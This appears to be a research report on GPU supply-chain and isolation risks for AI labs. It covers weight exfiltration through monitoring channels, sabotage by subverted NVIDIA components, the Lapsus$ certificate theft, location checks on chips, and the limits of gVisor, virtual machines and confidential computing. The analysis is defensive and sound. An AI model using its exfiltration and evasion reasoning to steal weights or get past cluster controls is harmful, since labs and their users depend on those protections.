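CUDA libraries are closed and very large, which makes a small change easy to miss. But they run with only the job's own permissions, so the kernel can monitor what they do. Labs that also use TPUs or Trainium can run the same calculation on both kinds of chip and investigate any difference larger than normal rounding would cause. This could expose tampering with results, but it wouldn't reveal a library that only copied data.

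The Container Toolkit would be the easiest to check, because it is open source and leaves visible traces on the host. But since it runs as root, a malicious version could install something less visible and then behave normally.

### Getting data out of a closed cluster

To steal a model's weights, a subverted component would have to get them out of the cluster as well as read them. In a cluster that can't connect to the outside, it would have to hide them in data that leaves anyway, which in some clusters includes monitoring figures, diagnostic files sent to a supplier and the model's answers to customers. These channels have little capacity compared with the size of a large model.

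A small secret such as an encryption key, typically 32 bytes long, could leave a closed cluster almost unnoticed. An attacker who already had the encrypted weights from a backup could then read them. Labs therefore need to protect encrypted copies even when they believe the key is safe inside the cluster.

A subverted component could sabotage a lab's work without sending any data out. It could stop GPUs on a set date, slow them down or introduce small errors into training. Engineers would quickly notice a collapse in accuracy like the one Lin and colleagues caused by altering cuBLAS. Smaller errors would be harder to tell apart from hardware faults or poorly chosen training settings.

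### The 2022 break-in

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's internal systems. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reported that NVIDIA had confirmed the theft of employees' passwords and some proprietary information. The group claimed to have 1 TB of files, including source code for GPU drivers, but NVIDIA did not confirm the amount. Threatpost, a security news site, also listed hardware schematics, firmware data and password hashes for more than 71,000 employees.

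Lapsus$ threatened to publish NVIDIA's hardware files unless the company released new firmware removing the cryptocurrency mining limit from all 30-series gaming cards, according to the demand quoted by Venafi, which sells certificate management tools. The group would have had less need for blackmail if it could build and sign firmware itself. This suggests that it hadn't reached the systems NVIDIA uses to do so, although it may simply have preferred an official update.

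The files they leaked included two old code-signing certificates, which let people sign software as NVIDIA. Windows usually rejects drivers signed with an expired certificate, but according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, it is more lenient with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. One of the two certificates had expired in 2014, according to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), so Windows could still accept a driver signed with it in 2022.

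People soon used NVIDIA's stolen code-signing certificates to sign malware. Dissent (2022), in *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates*, relays a report that the signed files included backdoors, the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, and Cobalt Strike, a product for simulated attacks that criminals also use. Researchers found the files on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads for malware. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* describes the certificates as abused "in the wild". The VirusTotal samples alone are weaker evidence of real attacks, because an upload doesn't show that the file infected anyone. Venafi mentions a suggestion that people uploaded some files to test whether antivirus programs would accept them.

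NVIDIA said at the time that it had strengthened its network, brought in incident-response specialists and notified law enforcement.

The break-in is a poor guide to what could happen on Linux servers in a data centre. The criminals disguised their own programs as NVIDIA's, and there is no sign that they changed anything NVIDIA released. They still had to get each program onto a victim's computer. A Linux server that enforces module signatures normally wouldn't trust NVIDIA's old Windows certificates. NVIDIA signs its Linux package repositories and GSP firmware with other keys, and the reports on the leak describe only the Windows certificates.

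The thefts of passwords and source code are more relevant. A quieter group with the same access could have spent months looking for a way into the build systems instead of announcing itself. Anyone with the source code of closed components can also search them for flaws far more easily than other outsiders.

No later compromise of NVIDIA's build systems, package repositories or container registry is widely known. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because intruders who wanted to tamper with a release would try to stay hidden.

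### China's accusation and NVIDIA's denial

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. According to PC Gamer, the summons came after the US had lifted its restrictions on the H20.

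The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it a reason to encourage doubts about NVIDIA. American politicians were already proposing location checks on exported chips, so the regulator may have mistaken a proposal for an existing feature.

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, denied the claim in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Outsiders can't fully verify his denial because the firmware is closed, and testing a chip's behavior could miss a hidden function that responds only to a command they don't know. Still, Chinese laboratories have H20s, skilled engineers and a strong motive to find such a function, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

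### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against the smuggling of advanced chips, mainly to China. Under its 2025 text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a "chip security mechanism" can be in software, firmware or hardware, or it can be physical.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version accepted existing security practices as security mechanisms, did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips.

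By November the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the Act cleared the last negotiations over the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, which describes it as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Exporters might therefore be able to comply without putting anything new on the chip. The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the whole defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

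### NVIDIA's location checks

NVIDIA has built a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on each server sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it said the service was optional, installed by the customer and unable to change a GPU's settings.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control office. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA has not given a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found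 no published penalties.

The service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals can't travel faster than light, so a server that replies within a few milliseconds must be within a few hundred kilometres of the computer that contacted it. The server's owner can add a delay to make it seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always enough to tell which side of a border a nearby server is on.

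The new rule could apply to frontier developers through their suppliers. Anthropic, for instance, rents NVIDIA capacity from Nscale, a British company, but NVIDIA hasn't said whether the rule depends on where a supplier is based or where its servers are.

### Would these functions weaken every customer?

NVIDIA argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure, because an attacker who learned to use it could turn it against every customer. Reber cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government kept a way to unlock the messages, and researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Reber does not object to optional software that the user controls.

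The Act's supporters are mainly concerned about smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, urged the committee to make chip companies detect and prevent it. The 2025 bill also tried to appeal to customers by arguing that better checks could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. On the other side, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, warns that new requirements could push foreign customers towards Chinese chips. It quotes an industry association that calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

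NVIDIA's argument is strongest against remote shutdown. Such a function would need a command that works on every GPU, and anyone who gained the ability to send it could halt training at several labs at once. A function that only reports location would be much less useful to an attacker, since the locations of large data centres are often already public.

A smuggler controls the server, so a check that the smuggler can't remove probably has to be in hardware or firmware, where a lab can't remove it or easily inspect it either. Fleet Intelligence avoids this by running as ordinary software, but a smuggler can leave it off. It works mainly on customers who have agreed to report their GPUs, because NVIDIA or the government has a reason to visit if a GPU stops reporting.

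Fleet Intelligence is another privileged dependency. NVIDIA's instructions tell administrators to install the agent as root, and it needs a closed-source version of NVIDIA's monitoring software. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for the agent lists a fix for a flaw that could have let someone insert commands into the agent's database queries. The agent's own source is open, so a lab can check that it only reads data, but would have to repeat the check with each update. The agent also needs a connection to NVIDIA's cloud, which an air-gapped cluster can't provide. A subverted version could use that connection to send out other data.

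The requirement also weakens part of NVIDIA's argument. In 2025 Reber defended monitoring software as optional and under the customer's control, but a neocloud outside the US will soon have to accept it. Commercial pressure can lead companies to adopt such software even without a rule. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia said the company would adopt the tool if that helped get its GPU orders approved.

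### Reasons to expect this attack and to doubt it

A subverted driver release could reach several frontier developers within weeks and give the attacker control of every server that installed it. Even customers who block all other outside access to their clusters have to install NVIDIA's updates.

Attackers have sent malicious updates through another supplier. In 2020 intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in signed updates to Orion, network-monitoring software from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. Signatures and ordinary testing did not catch the code, which went unnoticed for months until the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network.

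That case also shows the main risk for the attacker, whose use of the access led to their discovery. NVIDIA's drivers go to far more people than Orion did, including gamers, universities and Chinese companies that are already suspicious of NVIDIA. Malicious code could stay inactive on all but a few chosen servers, but every customer would still have a copy. Anyone who found it later could tell which release it came in.

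The attack would also be difficult. The intruder would need access to NVIDIA's build systems, a good understanding of the code, and a change that passes NVIDIA's tests on many kinds of hardware. To persist through updates, the intruder would have to get the change into each new version or leave something on the servers that survives an update. A government with legal power over NVIDIA could try to compel it to make the change, but NVIDIA would have strong commercial reasons to resist, because it could lose customers around the world if the change were discovered.

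An attacker who wants a single model usually has easier options, such as a researcher's stolen account, a malicious package or one of the many driver flaws that a lab hasn't yet fixed. A malicious update makes more sense for a patient state that wants access to many labs, or to a cluster that admits almost nothing except updates. Getting weights out of such a cluster would be very hard, so a state might find it more practical to damage a rival's training runs than to steal the resulting models.

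## Which isolation measures limit the damage, and what do they still trust?

A lab cannot find every flaw in NVIDIA's software, so it also needs isolation measures that limit what an attacker gains from the flaws it misses. Each measure works only if certain hardware and software, called its trusted computing base, behaves correctly. On a GPU server, that base nearly always includes some of NVIDIA's code.

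### Containers and gVisor

The easiest measure is to install the current Container Toolkit and run it in its default CDI mode. This fixes the published container escapes and reduces how much NVIDIA's code handles files from the image. However, the remaining hooks still run as root, and NVIDIA documents that the GPU Operator's containers are allowed to load kernel modules. Any program in a GPU container can also send requests to the host's kernel driver. Wiz therefore advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, especially where several customers share a service.

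gVisor, Google's stronger sandbox for containers, handles most system calls itself. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it also includes a proxy for NVIDIA's driver. The proxy copies each request from the container and forwards it to the real driver only if the request is on a list of supported ones. gVisor's developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs. A Linux filter blocks every other request, even if an attacker takes over the sandbox program.

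An attacker in a gVisor container therefore can't use a driver flaw that only unlisted requests trigger. The attacker can still exploit flaws that listed requests trigger, because the proxy forwards those requests almost unchanged. gVisor also doesn't check the buffers that the GPU reads and writes by direct memory access, so it is unlikely to stop an attack like GPUBreach, which took over the host by having the GPU write false data for the driver.

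gVisor's developers call its overhead negligible. That is plausible, since programs send most GPU commands without going through the kernel. Compatibility is the larger cost. The proxy has to know the exact layout of each driver version's requests, so a lab may have to wait for a new gVisor release before it can install a driver fix. gVisor lists only the older mode of NVIDIA's container runtime as supported, so a lab that wants both gVisor and CDI may not be able to combine them.

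Google's managed Kubernetes avoids that conflict by connecting GPUs with its own software. However, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, sandboxed GPU jobs can't use remote direct memory access (RDMA) by default. Large training runs normally need RDMA to exchange data between servers, so gVisor is better suited to inference and small experiments.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (the guest) offers stronger protection when it has a whole GPU to itself, though Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* still describes this option as experimental in Docker's own sandboxes. In this setup, the NVIDIA kernel driver runs in the guest's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver gains control of the guest, including any weights there, but needs another flaw to reach the host. The same should apply to the last step of GPUBreach, because the driver it corrupts belongs to the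 guest. Jobs that share a guest can still attack each other, so the protection is best when each job has its own.

The drawbacks are that operators must maintain an operating system and driver in every guest, and nothing else can use a guest's GPUs while it holds them. The trusted computing base still includes the hypervisor, the host's kernel, the IOMMU that confines the GPU to the guest's memory, and the GPU's firmware, which stays on the card when it passes to the next guest.

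In October 2026 a flaw in the host's Linux kernel, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), came to light. Specially made network packets from a guest virtual machine could make the host leak its memory, crash or run the attacker's code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw during a challenge by Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine.

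Yibelo demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live service. Each packet could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, the length of a typical encryption key, and a guest could keep sending packets. He crashed a host and gained administrator control only on his own test machines. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read customers' files or secrets, and there were no reports of real attacks. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

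The fault was in the host's networking code, not in the hypervisor, so removing NVIDIA's driver from the host wouldn't have helped. Better configuration wouldn't have helped either, since pwn.ai found no mistakes in Vercel's. The first fix was deliberately partial. Virtual machines are still worth using, because an attacker who starts with an NVIDIA flaw would also need a flaw like this one.

### Shared GPUs and single-tenant hosts

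Labs that run many small jobs often split GPUs among those jobs. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each job its own share of the GPU's memory and computing units. In containers, however, all the partitions use the same kernel driver and firmware, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw still gains control of the whole server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research that found problems with MIG's isolation.

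Sharing methods with weaker isolation let several programs use the whole GPU, either in turns or at the same time. Lin and colleagues report that their attack works when programs run simultaneously through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Google advises customers not to let sandboxed containers take turns on a GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them.

Virtual GPUs give each virtual machine its own driver, but they also add a program to the host, NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which had the only critical flaw in the September 2026 batch.

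A lab can instead run only one job at a time on each server, so an attacker who takes over the host finds no other job's weights there. The lab still has to reinstall the server's software between jobs and keep powerful cluster credentials off the host. A job that needs one GPU also leaves seven idle on a typical server. Labs can reduce this waste by letting jobs share a server when they handle the same models and have the same users.

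### Error correction and limits on outgoing traffic

Error-correcting memory blocks GPUBreach as implemented, but it modestly reduces usable memory and speed and does not protect against ordinary software flaws. Newer memory, such as HBM3, also corrects errors inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect this to reduce the threat but not remove it.

Limits on outgoing traffic are meant to keep the weights inside the cluster even after an attacker has obtained them. They help no matter which component failed, and even against a malicious update, but they don't prevent sabotage or the theft of something as small as a key. Their main drawback is that they inconvenience researchers who need to move large files.

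The limits also depend on who makes the network equipment that enforces them. NVIDIA's newest server racks, Vera Rubin NVL72, include its own network adapters and switches. A lab that enforces its limits on that equipment would rely on NVIDIA for both the GPUs and the barrier around them, so another company's equipment is a better choice.

### How confidential computing works

NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to keep a workload secret from whoever runs the server. It needs a processor that can run protected virtual machines using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have. NVIDIA's hardware extends this protection to the GPU.

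Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process on an H100 by modifying the open kernel modules and intercepting the closed parts' requests:

1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, including the GSP firmware that the driver supplies.
2. The kernel driver in the guest and the GSP agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for each channel between them, 44 in all on an H100.
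3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that covers nearly all of its memory. When the researchers read every register address from the host, 99.78% returned zero.
4. A checking program in the guest obtains the GPU's certificates. These link a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture to NVIDIA's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case somebody has altered the driver, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
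5. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, which include hashes of its firmware and settings. The checking program compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the guest can set the GPU to accept work.

The guest checks the GPU in this process. A customer checks the guest separately, through a signed report from the Intel or AMD processor. Together, the reports are evidence that the customer is using genuine hardware with approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or that the programs in the guest are harmless.

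Data is encrypted whenever it passes between the guest and the GPU. The guest encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the data as encrypted in GPU memory too, but Gu and colleagues describe it as unencrypted there. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes GPU memory as firewalled but not encrypted, which fits its finding that calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed.

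NVIDIA doesn't appear to have explained why this mode requires the open kernel modules. One likely reason is that the mode needs the GSP, while the closed modules can run without it. Another is that Linux restricts some of its internal functions to modules with a compatible licence. The requirement also benefits customers, who can read and rebuild the code that negotiates the keys. However, that code passes some of the keys to the closed CUDA user-mode driver, and Gu and colleagues could observe only from outside how the driver handles them.

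### What confidential computing costs

The GPU's calculations lose almost no speed, but its communication with the guest slows considerably. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, a program's transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB a second. Asad and Grunseid found that launching a function on a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. The delay made each step 2.4 times as long in a test that imitated a language model and launched 181 functions per step. Bundling the launches into a single command cut the slowdown to 4%.

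| Workload | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model with tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Serving a model with tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Serving a model with tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Serving a model with unsuitable software or settings | B200 | 30–40% |
| Serving various models, mostly with default settings | One B300 | 1–28% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

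The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang of Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing, so the researchers have a reason to show that the slowdown is manageable. Most of Yin and Wang's results also come from single runs. Both pairs found, however, that the slowdown depends mainly on how often the software communicates with the GPU. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the lost speed. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential computing.

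A lab can probably accept this for serving models if its engineers adapt the software. It is harder to justify for training, because losing 10–13% of a large cluster's output is expensive and neither study measured traffic between servers, which such clusters depend on. NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode to prevent it from leaking protected data, so performance problems are harder to diagnose.

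### Known weaknesses

Gu and colleagues found that some information still leaks to the host. Messages between the driver and the GSP are encrypted, but their headers and queue positions are not. An attacker on the host could track the driver's activity and possibly make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The duration of some transfers also gave clues to their size. These leaks didn't expose the weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

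Confidential computing also doesn't protect the guest from code inside it. A hostile container that escapes into the guest's kernel can reach the same keys and data as the driver, so the lab still needs to update the toolkit and driver there. NVIDIA doesn't design confidential computing to keep the service available, and the host's operator can switch it off at any time.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed a physical attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the encrypted traffic and extracts secret keys. Earlier attacks of this type worked only on DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the host's operating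 system kernel and that the attack takes about three minutes.

With the extracted keys, an attacker can make an unprotected virtual machine look protected. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports weren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attacker could present a genuine report from another GPU. A customer might then send its weights to a machine where the operator could read them.

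Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. This is a serious gap for a lab that rents servers, because a dishonest cloud operator has both physical access and control of the host. Confidential computing is more reliable against a hacker who takes over the host remotely or an administrator who can't enter the data centre.

### Blackwell and Rubin support in 2026

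On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode gives one guest all the GPUs in a server but doesn't encrypt the links between them. Blackwell encrypts those links. Yin and Wang simultaneously ran two protected guests on one B300 server, each with two GPUs, and neither guest could see the other's GPUs. Data moved between a guest's GPUs at 510 GB a second, far faster than between the guest and a GPU.

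The guest still couldn't verify the Fabric Manager program or the routes it had set up between the GPUs, both of which the operator controls. Link encryption should limit what a wrong route reveals, but customers have to trust the operator's account of how it configured the connections.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also working on letting the GPU access a protected guest's memory directly, which would remove much of the overhead of the shared buffer. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's R590 driver still used the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for direct access in version 6.19, in February 2026.

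CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would offer systems based on Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, from the second half of the year. NVIDIA said in July that production was ramping up. It claims that confidential computing covers the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but no independent test of that claim appears to be public yet.

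### Why it doesn't protect against NVIDIA

Confidential computing shuts out the cloud operator by moving trust to the companies that make the chips. NVIDIA signs the firmware, puts the identity key in each GPU, controls the root certificate and publishes the reference values. Attestation would therefore probably accept firmware that somebody had altered before NVIDIA signed it. The guest also runs NVIDIA's kernel driver and libcuda, which handle the encryption keys.

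Confidential computing is less useful to a lab that owns its servers, because the lab has no outside cloud operator to exclude. The lab can still use it to protect weights from its own administrators or from an intruder on the host. An air-gapped lab would also need a way to check certificates and reference values without contacting NVIDIA's services.

### Measures against four threats

The table shows whether code in one job could use each threat to reach another job's weights. For a malicious update, it shows whether the update could expose any job's weights. "Stops" means that the attacker would need another flaw elsewhere, such as PwnEscape. The entries are judgements based on how the measures work, since few of the combinations have public tests.

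| Measure | Hostile container image | Driver memory flaw | Induced GPU memory errors | Malicious signed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched toolkit in CDI mode | Reduces: closes known escapes | No effect: jobs still reach the host's driver | No effect: doesn't control GPU memory | No effect: the update is trusted software |
| gVisor | Reduces: protects the Linux kernel, but not always container start-up | Reduces: blocks unlisted requests | No effect: doesn't check GPU memory access | No effect: the driver runs outside the sandbox |
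| One virtual machine per job, whole GPU passed through | Stops: an escape reaches only the guest | Stops: the driver runs in the guest | Stops: the GPU holds only that guest's data | No effect: every guest installs the update |
| MIG partitions in containers | No effect: the host is still shared | No effect: all partitions share a driver | No known effect: untested | No effect: all partitions share a driver and firmware |
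| Virtual GPUs | Stops: an escape reaches only the guest | Reduces: the manager on the host has flaws too | Reduces: some set-ups lack the memory feature GPUBreach needs | No effect: guests and host run NVIDIA's code |
| One job per server, reinstalled afterwards | Reduces: no other weights there, but perhaps credentials | Reduces: for the same reason | Reduces: for the same reason | No effect: every server installs the update |
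| Error-correcting memory | No effect: not a memory error | No effect: the fault is in software | Reduces: some multi-bit errors may get through | No effect: the code runs normally |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Reduces: slows the theft of weights | Reduces: slows the theft of weights | Reduces: slows the theft of weights | Reduces: slows theft but not sabotage |
| Confidential computing | Reduces: protects against the host, not code in the guest | Reduces: for the same reason | No known effect: untested | No effect: NVIDIA's signatures would be valid |

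Limits on outgoing traffic are the only measure in the table that helps against a malicious signed update, although compiling the kernel modules from source also helps in some cases.

### Which measures do labs and clouds use?

Google Cloud offers gVisor to customers who run untrusted code on GPUs, but tells them that it doesn't prevent every attack on NVIDIA's driver. Google also offers small virtual machines, which are a stronger barrier for sandboxed containers, but these don't support GPUs.

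GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and SpaceXAI among the clouds adopting Vera Rubin's confidential computing. Anthropic rents NVIDIA capacity from at least four of them: Microsoft, Lambda, Nscale and SpaceXAI. But Anthropic may not have turned the feature on, and it may well be using older GPUs in those clouds.

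Frontier labs publish little about how they separate jobs on their own GPU servers. Anthropic has said it limits outgoing data, but outsiders can't tell whether its research jobs run in separate virtual machines or share a kernel.
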